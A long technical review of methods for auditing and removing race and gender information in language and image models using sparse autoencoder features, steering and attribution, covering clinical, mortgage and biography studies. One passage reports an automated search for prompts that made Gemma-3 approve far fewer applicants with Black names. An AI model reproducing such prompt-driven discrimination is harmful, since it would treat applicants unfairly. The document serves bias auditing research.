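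That filter still excludes people in group photos and people who face away from the camera, and an auditor can check whether it excludes some demographic groups more than others. With 100 labelled people from each group, the auditor can estimate the share that passes the filter to within about ten percentage points. If 90% of White people pass and only 60% of Black people do, the auditor can give each remaining Black person 1.5 times the weight of each remaining White person. This restores the groups' shares but can't recover the features of the people whom the filter removed.

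## Case studies in language models

Text can indicate a person's gender or race through an explicit word such as "she" or "African-American", a first name, a dialect, or an indirect cue such as the need for a Spanish interpreter. A language model's SAE features fire on individual tokens, so an auditor has to work out which person each token is about. The sentence "He cares for his mother, who lives with her sister" would probably activate features for both genders, although its subject is a man. A chat can also reveal the gender of the user, who may not be the person the text describes.

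Most of the evidence on language models comes from detailed case studies of a few models and one kind of text. A case study can show that a particular model has a feature for race, and sometimes how that feature affects the output. But auditors can't use case studies to estimate how often a method works, partly because researchers are more likely to write a paper when they have found something. Even three successes in three randomly chosen models would be consistent with a true success rate below 40%.

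### Explicit and indirect cues

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared explicit and indirect cues to race in clinical notes. Some sentences in their dataset, C-REACT, state the patient's race outright, while others mention only a language or a country of origin. For each kind of sentence, they trained a linear probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then identified the words that each probe's direction for a racial group would make the model more likely to produce.

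With explicit cues, the top words were mostly names of groups, such as "Asian", "African" and "black". With indirect cues, they were mostly places, including Haiti and the Caribbean for Black patients, and Russia for White patients in all three models. Among White patients whose notes mentioned a language, Russian was the most common. An auditor who ranked features on these sentences would therefore probably find a feature for Russia near the top for White patients, even with perfect labels. That ranking would be of little use at a hospital with few Russian patients.

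Hu and colleagues studied the models' own neurons, without an SAE. They ranked neurons in the last four layers by how closely each one's output vector matched the probe's direction. The two kinds of cue produced partly different lists of neurons. In Llama, a neuron that promotes "African" and "Afro" was on both lists, while one that promotes "tropical", "jungle" and "Congo" came from the indirect cues.

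Language models can also be very poor detectors when the cues are indirect. When Hu and colleagues asked the models to infer race from sentences with only indirect cues, Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made only 36 errors, mostly by labelling White patients as Asian, and Mistral made 21, mostly by labelling White patients as Black. If an auditor used Llama's answers as pseudo-labels, features for Russia would probably move up the ranking for Asian patients.

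To test whether the neurons caused these errors, the researchers multiplied the neurons' positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so that each neuron acted strongly against its usual direction. Changing neurons found through explicit cues corrected all of Qwen's misclassifications, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Changing neurons found through indirect cues had less effect. But 400 of Llama's 413 errors concerned White patients, so suppressing the answer "Asian" could correct many of them without making the model better at interpreting the cues. The result would be more informative with corresponding figures for Asian patients.

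First names fall between explicit and indirect cues. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked Google's open Gemma-2 language models to assign a gender and a race to 400 names. The 9-billion-parameter model got 87.3% of genders and 94.9% of races right, while the 2-billion-parameter model got only 80.8% and 61.8%. In one form of the task, Shan and Mueller correlated SAE features with the model's own answers, using those answers in place of labels.

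The larger model's gender errors were concentrated among names such as Chiharu and Jiao, which it often labelled female. These errors could make features for Asian names rank higher for "female".

### Race in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched for race features using discharge summaries from Black and White patients. They ran each summary through Gemma-2 and an SAE with about 16,000 features, and kept each feature's maximum activation over the whole text. They then used the patients' self-reported race as labels to train a linear probe, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and took the feature with the largest weight as the model's "Black" feature.

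By itself, this feature had an AUC of 0.63 for race in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.72 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Although only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, these AUCs aren't enough to show that the feature also picks up indirect cues. If a tenth of the patients were Black and all the explicit mentions were in their summaries, a feature that fired only on those mentions would have an AUC of about 0.72.

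The passages on which the features fired most strongly are better evidence. Some contained "Black" or "African-American", and others mentioned conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). But the features also fired on incarceration, gunshot wounds, an altercation with the police, and cocaine. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One of the passages that activated it most was about a patient whose son was in prison, so the triggering word didn't describe the patient.

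#### Steering towards a race

Ahsan and Wallace then tested whether the feature affects Gemma-2's output. They gave the model summaries of 500 hospital stays and asked it to state the patient's race, judge whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain the answer. They repeated this after raising the activation of the race feature $r$ to

$$z_r'=z_r+\alpha z_{\max},$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest activation of any feature on the same input. For the Black feature, $\alpha$ was 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.06 in the larger one.

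| | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "Yes" answers, Black feature | +51 points | +80 points |
| Change in "Yes" answers, white feature | −1 point | +9 points |
| Outputs naming the patient as Black, Black feature | 100% | 78% |
| Outputs naming the patient as white, white feature | 80% | 100% |

None of the explanations mentioned race as a reason, so a doctor who read them would not have learned what had changed the answer.

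The effect is very large, but its cause is less clear. The feature fires on violence and prison as well as on Black identity, so raising it may add all three to the model's representation of the patient. The predicted risk could then rise because the patient resembles someone from a note about crime, and it might have risen without any reference to race. The features for white identity are not a clean comparison because they came from later layers. Ahsan and Wallace found no feature in the middle layers that fired only on white as a race, and the candidates also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell".

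The smaller model has other features for African-American identity, and steering with one that doesn't fire on crime would help separate the two explanations. The researchers chose $\alpha$ on 100 separate summaries by maximising the share of "Yes" answers relative to perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. The results therefore show how far the feature can push the answer, which may be much further than it does in ordinary use.

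#### Removing the race features

Switching off the Black feature worked well in a simple task. Ahsan and Wallace asked Gemma-2 to invent 500 short patient histories for each of three conditions on which the feature fires strongly, and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared this with leaving the model unchanged and with adding an instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics.

| Condition | Model | Unmodified | With instruction | Feature switched off |
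|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The realistic tasks used real hospital notes or detailed cases of patients in pain. The researchers made two versions of each that differed in the patient's stated race (and, in the pain cases, name), then asked the model whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. The race gap was the difference between the two versions in how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No". They measured it in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

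Switching off race features made little difference here. For fibroids, switching off nine reduced the gap from 0.51 to about 0.46, and for gestational hypertension, switching off seven reduced it from 0.18 to about 0.15. Switching off features had no effect on the gap for cocaine abuse or on either model's gap for pain medication, and extending the removal to five layers didn't help. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, although for cocaine abuse it shifted the answers too far towards "Yes" for white patients.

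Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model's information about race is more dispersed in realistic tasks and more mixed up with medical concepts. The measurements also differ. In the invented histories, success depends on how often the model writes "Black", which a feature that promotes that word could easily control. In the realistic tasks, race is already in the text, and by the middle layers, where the researchers intervened, the model may have copied it to later tokens in a form that other features represent. Switching off race features from the earliest layers onwards would test this.

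### Mortgage decisions without race features

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used names as the only cue to race. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and asked the language model Gemma-3-12B to approve or deny each application. The two applications in a pair were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, so it did not appear to use race.

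The researchers then averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two applications in each pair. They steered the model by adding multiples of this average to its activity as it processed applications with White names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the average turned nearly all of 32 approvals into denials. Steering in the opposite direction turned few denials into approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, steering had the most effect on applications with Black names.

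This result came from steering far stronger than the effect of any name. At layer 24, the average difference was about 1% as large as the activity itself, so adding 40 times that difference changed the activity by about 40%. As a check, the researchers also steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which was much less effective. But those differences were also much smaller, so their size probably explains part of the contrast.

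A test without steering is more convincing. The researchers used another language model to search for instructions that would make Gemma-3 treat the two groups differently. One successful prompt told Gemma-3 to consider whether an applicant's "name and regional markers" suggested credibility, without mentioning race. On 500 new pairs, Gemma-3 approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Gemma-3 evidently has information about names that can affect its decisions, even though it didn't use that information under the ordinary prompt.

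Tripathy and Buckmann looked for this information with SAEs of about 16,000 features at four layers. For each feature $j$, they fitted a regression of its activation on application $i$:

$$a_{ij}=c_j+\beta_j\,\mathrm{Black}_i+X_i^\top\lambda_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$\mathrm{Black}_i$ is 1 for a Black name and 0 for a White one, and $X_i$ contains the credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. None of the features with the largest absolute values of $\beta_j$ had a recognisable connection with race.

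They suggest that the model may spread information about race over many features, so that none stands out, or that SAEs of this size may be too small to contain a feature for race. An auditor could test the second explanation by repeating the search with a larger SAE.

The ranking might also have missed a race feature. Because the applications come in matched pairs, $\beta_j$ is the difference in average activation between Black and White names, so ranking by it favours features with large activations. Dividing $\beta_j$ by its standard error would correct this. The researchers also measured the difference between names at the final token, where the model gives its decision, and apparently applied the SAEs there too. A feature for Black names may fire on the name and be inactive by the end of the application. Ahsan and Wallace avoided this problem by taking each feature's maximum activation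 over the whole text.

### Choosing features by their descriptions

An auditor can also search public libraries such as Neuronpedia for features whose machine-written descriptions mention race or gender.

However, these descriptions depend heavily on the passages a language model used to write them. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in Gemma-2 described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that fired in hospital notes on heart valve replacement. Another, supposedly about highways, fired on words related to blood flow, such as "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new descriptions from clinical text, used these to pick the seven and nine race features for their realistic tasks, and removed false positives by hand. One feature fired on ethnicity in general, although its new description mentioned only Russian ethnicity.

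Even a correct description can leave out what an auditor most needs to know. In the smaller model, the new description of the Black feature mentions only that it responds to the term "African-American". An auditor who searched for "crime" would miss the feature, and one who searched for "race" would find it but would have to read the activating passages to learn of its connection to prison and cocaine.

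*Retrieval is Enough* reports how accurately a user's gender can be guessed from features selected by description. It uses versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained, some to treat every user as a man and others to treat every user as a woman, without saying so. An SAE identifies the most distinctive features for a prompt, a filter keeps those whose descriptions explicitly concern gender, and a language model guesses the user's gender from the remaining features. The guesses were right 72% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on prompts that asked directly about the user. This implies about 86% accuracy on ordinary questions if both kinds of prompt count equally. Without the filter, overall accuracy fell to chance.

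The filter therefore helps, but the information was clearly available in a better form, since a method that compares the model's activity with a direction built from pairs of sentences reached 94% without an SAE.

The same paper also tests how well a description predicts a feature's behaviour. It takes ten concepts, each defined by a feature's description, such as references to JSON objects (a data format used in programming), and measures how well each feature's activation identifies texts containing its concept. The average AUC was 0.70. None of the concepts was a sensitive attribute, but the result suggests that an auditor shouldn't treat a feature as a reliable detector just because its description fits.

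#### Checking descriptions with a judge

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use feature descriptions to analyse large collections of text. They pass each document through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, take each feature's maximum activation over the tokens, and treat the feature's description as a label for the document. The activations describe the documents, which may have been written by people or by a different model.

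To test the labels, the researchers compared film descriptions of different genres and answers in different tones. For each comparison, they took the five features whose frequencies differed most. GPT-5 then scored how well these features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same concept, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. This is a good result for well-known categories, but the researchers didn't run the same test for gender or race.

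They also looked for pairs of features that fire on the same documents more often than chance would predict. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}.$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents on which feature $i$ fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share on which features $i$ and $j$ both fire. The measure is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always fire together. The test that checked these pairs used a threshold of 0.6. Two features that each fire on 5% of documents pass if they fire together on at least 2.4% of documents.

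In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language tended to fire on the same comments as features for race, gender and religion. Because some feature descriptions were wrong, Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite them, then had a judge model check whether each concept was present in each comment. This check mostly confirmed the broad pattern.

The judge can catch a bad description, but it uses the same text as the SAE. It can confirm that a comment mentions Black people, but not whether its author is Black or whether the offensive words are aimed at the people mentioned. The SAE's library also has gaps. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the features. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the SAE's developer, had removed many harmful features, which an auditor looking for racial slurs might need.

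### SHIFT and the pronoun problem

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method for removing irrelevant features from a classifier built on a language model. SHIFT uses attribution to find the features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions. A person then reads examples on which each feature fires, judges whether the feature is relevant to the task, and switches off the irrelevant ones. If the classifier relies on gender, the person can correct this without gender labels and without suspecting the problem beforehand.

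The test used professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The researchers trained classifiers to separate professors from nurses on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

They applied SHIFT to two models. In Pythia-70M, a very small research model, they judged 55 of 67 influential features to be irrelevant. In Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 to be irrelevant. The "gender" columns below show how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender (ideally 50%), and the other columns show its accuracy on the worst of the four groups.

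| | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma-2, gender | Gemma-2, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 87.4% | 24.4% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features switched off | 87.5% | 24.4% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 52.0% | 89.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 54.3% | 62.9% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 49.4% | 91.9% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

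Switching off random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. Before retraining, switching off features chosen by human judgement worked better than switching off those chosen with gender labels on Pythia, and slightly worse on Gemma-2. Retraining on the same one-sided biographies then restored accuracy without bringing back the reliance on gender.

#### Is the test too easy?

Critics have objected that SHIFT could pass this test by switching off features for single words such as "she". They repeated the experiment on Pythia and switched off only the ten features from the model's input layer. At that layer the model has not yet combined information from different words, so a feature can respond only to individual tokens. Worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, nearly as high as with all 55 features switched off. It was 58.5% when they switched off only the other 45.

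The critics then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a linear probe on an early layer of Pythia, without using SAE features. The probe's worst-group accuracy was 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A probe on the later layer used in the original experiment worked less well, with an overall accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining.

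According to a reply to this criticism, deleting words does as well on these biographies, but SHIFT could have failed and didn't. The retrained classifier might have recovered gender from whatever the removed features left behind. Deleting words also requires knowing which cue is the problem, while reading the features can reveal a cue that nobody expected. According to the same reply, SHIFT may still have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, and the results without input-layer features are very weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

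Some of that evidence comes from Gemma-2. Marks and colleagues had no SAE for its input layer, and SHIFT with retraining still reached 92.9%. But features in the next few layers can also respond mostly to single words, so the result doesn't rule out the critics' explanation.

Another objection is to the claim that SHIFT needs no data that separates gender from profession. To interpret the features, Marks and colleagues looked at examples from a large general collection of text, which surely contains female professors and male nurses and may have supplied the variation missing from the training biographies. But people could probably have interpreted the features about as well from the biographies alone. This would be easy to check by showing the judges examples from the training set instead.

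A harder test of SHIFT would use biographies without names, pronouns or titles, leaving only indirect cues to gender, such as membership of a women's professional association or a career break after the birth of a child. Deleting a short list of words would no longer be enough, and the people judging the features would have to decide whether a career break is relevant to somebody's profession.

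## Experiments that change the selected features

A feature can track gender perfectly without affecting the model's output. Suppose a language model recommends job applicants, and one of its features fires on every "she" in their applications. If no later layer uses that feature, switching it off won't change any recommendation. An auditor with a correct gender label for every applicant still wouldn't know this, because the labels don't show how the model uses its features.

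In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) worked out when ranking features by association can predict the effect of changing a feature, and tested such predictions on four language models.

### Intervention attribution

Write $H$ for the model's internal activity on an input, $F(H)$ for an output the auditor cares about, and $\Delta(H)$ for the edit, meaning the vector that an ablation or steering adds to $H$. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as the average of the edit times the output's gradient:

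$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb E\left[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\right].$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as the activity moves in any direction. Suppose a feature fires at 4 on one text and at 0 on another, and on the first text the output rises by 0.05 for each unit of the feature. Switching the feature off should lower the output by 0.2 on the first text and not change it on the second, an average change of −0.1. One backward pass per text gives the gradient for every feature, so the auditor doesn't have to switch off 16,384 features one at a time.

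The same feature can have a large attribution for one kind of edit and a small one for another, because each edit changes the model's activations differently. Steering adds the same vector to the activations for every input, ablation removes more where the feature fires more strongly, and projection changes activations even on inputs where the feature never fires.

### Why correlations leave the effect open

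Suppose features A and B have equal activations on every text the auditor has. A model that uses only A and a model that uses only B could then give identical outputs on all those texts, so every correlation would be the same for both and the auditor couldn't tell them apart. Steering A alone would distinguish them, because it would change the first model's output but not the second's.

Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit points even partly outside the directions in which the observed inputs differ, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Correlations, differences in averages, probe weights and any other statistic calculated from the observed activations and outputs therefore cannot determine its size or sign. The proof adds to the output a term that is zero on every observed input but nonzero along the edit.

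The experiments compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can differ in at most ten directions. The models' vectors have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, so, unsurprisingly, more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit's length lay outside the observed directions. A million photographs probably vary in all 512 of CLIP's dimensions, in which case the proof would not rule out learning the effect from the data.

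Even then, a simple probe can predict the wrong effect. Such a probe fits a straight line to the output as a function of the feature and multiplies the line's slope by the average edit. Its prediction, $\rho(\Delta)$, differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta)-\alpha(\Delta)=s+c-e.$$

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each, with the two activation values equally common:

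| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, $s$ | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable, $c$ | A and B always equal | B | Add 1 to A | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance, $e$ | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual arises when the output is curved. A line through the points of $x^3$ at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The omitted-variable term arises when another variable changes with the feature but the edit leaves it unchanged, as with A and B. The edit-gradient covariance arises when an ablation removes the most from the inputs on which the model is most sensitive.

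In the last row, the probe agrees with the real ablation. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half the inputs and stays at 0 on the rest, an average change of −0.5. The gradient describes the effect of a small change and may not be accurate for a full ablation, so the attribution also has to be checked against real interventions.

### Tests on four language models

The tests used GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The models performed eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a person's birthplace, giving the opposite of a word, or adding two numbers. None of the tasks concerned a sensitive attribute. The researchers selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. Most candidate features came from FDFI, a statistical method that scores a feature's importance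 while accounting for its correlation with other features.

With very small steering steps, the attribution matched the real effect almost perfectly, which mainly confirms that the calculation is correct, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. When the steering step equalled the feature's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for at least 93% of features. At five times that step, the attribution was off by more than half for most of FDFI's features.

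Switching off single features is a harder test because the researchers could not choose a conveniently small step:

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with real effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with real effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

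The probe's scores look worse than coin-flipping because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. This probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, even if the feature fires earlier in the prompt. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all positions, which almost eliminates this problem. The sign these probes predicted still disagreed with the attribution for roughly 34% to 54% of features on three of the models and 16% on Llama. On most models, then, the averaging probes were not much better than guessing.

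In one example, FDFI's ranking of features did not match their effects. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Of the 39 features FDFI selected for this task, switching off the top-ranked one changed the probability only to 0.353, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size. The gradient predicted both changes closely. However, the researchers chose this example after seeing their aggregate results, using a rule that required attribution to do better. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, switching off the 23rd feature raised the probability by only 0.014 and 0.007.

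For 28 combinations of model and task, they also used each rule to choose up to ten features, switched them off together and measured the effect on held-out prompts. In all 28, features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. Attribution also had a larger effect in 24 than difference in average activation, the rule closest to DIAL's. It had a larger effect than FDFI in 23, but the uncertainty across tasks was too large to tell which is better, and FDFI had the larger average effect on Gemma-2-2B. A larger effect isn't always desirable, since switching off features needed for grammar would also have a large effect.

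These results probably overstate how useful association would be for someone ranking features by gender, because the researchers trained the probes on the same output they then tried to change. A gender score is based on the person described in the input, which is less directly related to what the model does.

### A feature must fire and must matter

High sensitivity alone is also a poor guide. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked SAE features by how well their decoder directions matched a probe for truth, and separately by the size of the output's gradient. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common. They then switched off 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed:

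| Features switched off | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Best match with the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

A large gradient means that changing the feature would change the output, but switching off a feature that hardly fires has little effect. Intervention attribution accounts for this by multiplying the gradient by the change the edit makes to the feature's activation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an extreme case from a toy model whose true features the researchers knew. One SAE feature matched a true feature with a cosine similarity of 0.92, but it never fired when that true feature was present, so ablating it had no effect.

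Tiwari and colleagues chose the most effective set in the table without using gradients. They combined each feature's activation with its match to the probe, much as Karvonen and colleagues' ranking rule does. This worked in a case where the probe's direction clearly affected the answers, since removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of them. Ranking by association can therefore find influential features, but confirming their influence requires an intervention.

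### Gender and race

Shan and Mueller made the same comparison for sensitive attributes. They had Gemma-2-9B assign a gender, a race or an education level to 41 professions. They ranked the features twice, once by correlation with the demographic label and once by estimated effect on the model's answer, then switched off the top 100 features per layer from each list.

Removing the features ranked by effect reduced gender and race stereotypes more than removing the correlated features, and the model could still match names with genders and races. In one case, the skew in professions fell by 6% and accuracy on names rose by 0.75%. For education, removing the correlated features worked better, and removing the features ranked by effect made the answers more biased. Choosing features by their estimated effect on one answer evidently doesn't guarantee less bias across all answers. If a feature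 helps the model choose "Bachelor" for accountants, removing it might make the model give every profession the same education level.

Switching off features picked only because they are active on stereotypes can have little effect on a model's bias, or may even increase it. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports switching off the 100 top-ranked units in each of three parts of a language model, one unit at a time. This never made stereotyped sentences more than 2.38% less likely, and in between 41% and 51% of cases it made them more likely. Switching off single units can miss an attribute that the model spreads over many features, but the near-even split suggests that the ranking carried little information about the direction of a unit's effect.

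### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) suggest in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* why a feature that tracks a concept may be useless for steering. They distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely.

For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model then ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

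$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

The output score is the increase in $P$ over the same prompt without steering.

In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, while those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Features in between tended to score low on both. A low output score doesn't prove that a feature has no effect, because the score covers only 20 tokens and one prompt.

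One early feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A later feature promoted words for hair and had an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. This feature's input score was zero, meaning none of its top activating tokens were among the hair words it promoted. It may fire on the words that usually come just before "hair".

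Gender could work the same way. A ranking by association would put a feature that fires on "she" near the top. But a feature that makes the model write "she" might fire one token earlier, before the text has mentioned anyone's gender, and so rank much lower.

Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text. They measure that gain against previously published scores, but their own unfiltered runs already beat those scores. Compared with the unfiltered runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features score badly. An auditor can use filtering to learn that a gender feature is unsuitable for steering, but it doesn't supply a better one.

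A lower-ranked feature may steer better than the top-ranked one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well, so lower-ranked features of this kind may be worth adding.

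### Readable features and steering

An auditor may hope that features with clear descriptions also control the model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure steering, they used AxBench's score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it still follows the instruction.

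The rank agreement (Kendall's $\tau_b$) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. Agreement was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among those with around 500 or more active features per token, though each of these groups had only 15 SAEs. The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable feature within an SAE steers well.

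Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. With $\mathcal I_k$ as the $k$ most likely tokens, they calculate

$$C_k(p)=-\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_k}\log p_j$$

before and after amplifying the feature, and prefer the features with the largest change in either direction.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
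|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The scores in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average, so the 52.52% figure probably averages the percentage improvements for individual SAEs. The researchers also tried several subsets of features and kept the best one for each SAE, which may have inflated the gains.

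After selection, interpretability had almost no relation to the percentage gain in steering ($\tau_b=-0.07$). Using percentage gain weakens this as evidence against interpretable features, because an SAE that steers badly at first has more room for a large gain. Change in confidence is also not specific to any concept. A feature could score high by raising the model's confidence about punctuation, so a search for gender features needs an output that involves gender.

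### One ranking for audit and another for removal

The aim of an audit is to learn what the model represents, including information it doesn't currently use. Ranking features by their association with the attribute suits this purpose, and the ranking's quality depends on how well the labels or detector scores match the true attribute. The ranking can miss information that the model spreads over many features. This may be why Tripathy and Buckmann found no race-related features, although their steering showed that demographic information could affect credit decisions.

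For removal, the auditor wants features whose ablation changes a particular behaviour. The auditor first chooses an output to measure, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she" after "The nurse said that". One backward pass per prompt then gives each feature's attribution, an estimate of how much ablating it would change that output. Ablating the top features on new prompts tests these estimates. The auditor should also measure an unrelated output, to catch features whose ablation damages the model in general. None of this requires knowing any real person's gender.

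*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) describes a similar method for decisions about people. To find a part of a model's internal activity that represents an applicant's race, the method searches for a set of directions in which an intervention changes the decision in the same way as changing the applicant's name. Someone still has to decide which names are typical of which group, but applicants don't have to report their race.

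For image search with CLIP, the calculation needs no approximation. Apart from a rescaling, a photograph's similarity to a query $q$ is linear in the photograph's vector, so switching off feature $j$ lowers it by exactly $a_j(d_j\cdot q)$. The difference in average similarity between women and men therefore changes by

$$-\left(\bar a_j^{\text{women}}-\bar a_j^{\text{men}}\right)(d_j\cdot q).$$

DIAL's score has the same first factor but uses the direction of the gender prompt instead of the query. Suppose a feature fires 2 units more strongly on women and its decoder direction is at right angles to "a photo of a CEO". It belongs near the top of an audit list, but switching it off doesn't change the gap for that search. Switching off a feature that fires only 0.5 units more strongly on women, with $d_j\cdot q=0.02$, changes the gap by 0.01. Because this output compares women with men, the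 auditor needs a gender score for each photograph, which reintroduces the detector's errors.

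## Checks against chance, retraining and simpler baselines

An SAE has so many features that some will correlate with gender by chance, even if the detector makes no mistakes. Other features may disappear when someone retrains the SAE. A feature that passes both checks may still track gender no better than something the auditor could have found without an SAE. Researchers have studied each of these problems, though rarely with sensitive attributes.

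### Chance correlations

Suppose the auditor replaces the gender scores with random numbers. Most features will then have a correlation near zero, but the largest correlation will not. For $m$ features and $n$ inputs, it is roughly

$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m)}{n-1}}.$$

With 16,384 features and 1,000 photographs, the largest chance correlation is about 0.14, so a feature that tops the list with a correlation of 0.12 may have nothing to do with gender. The number of photographs matters far more than the number of features. With 100 photographs the largest chance correlation is about 0.46, and with a million it is 0.005. Using 34 million features, as in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, only raises it from 0.14 to 0.19 for 1,000 photographs.

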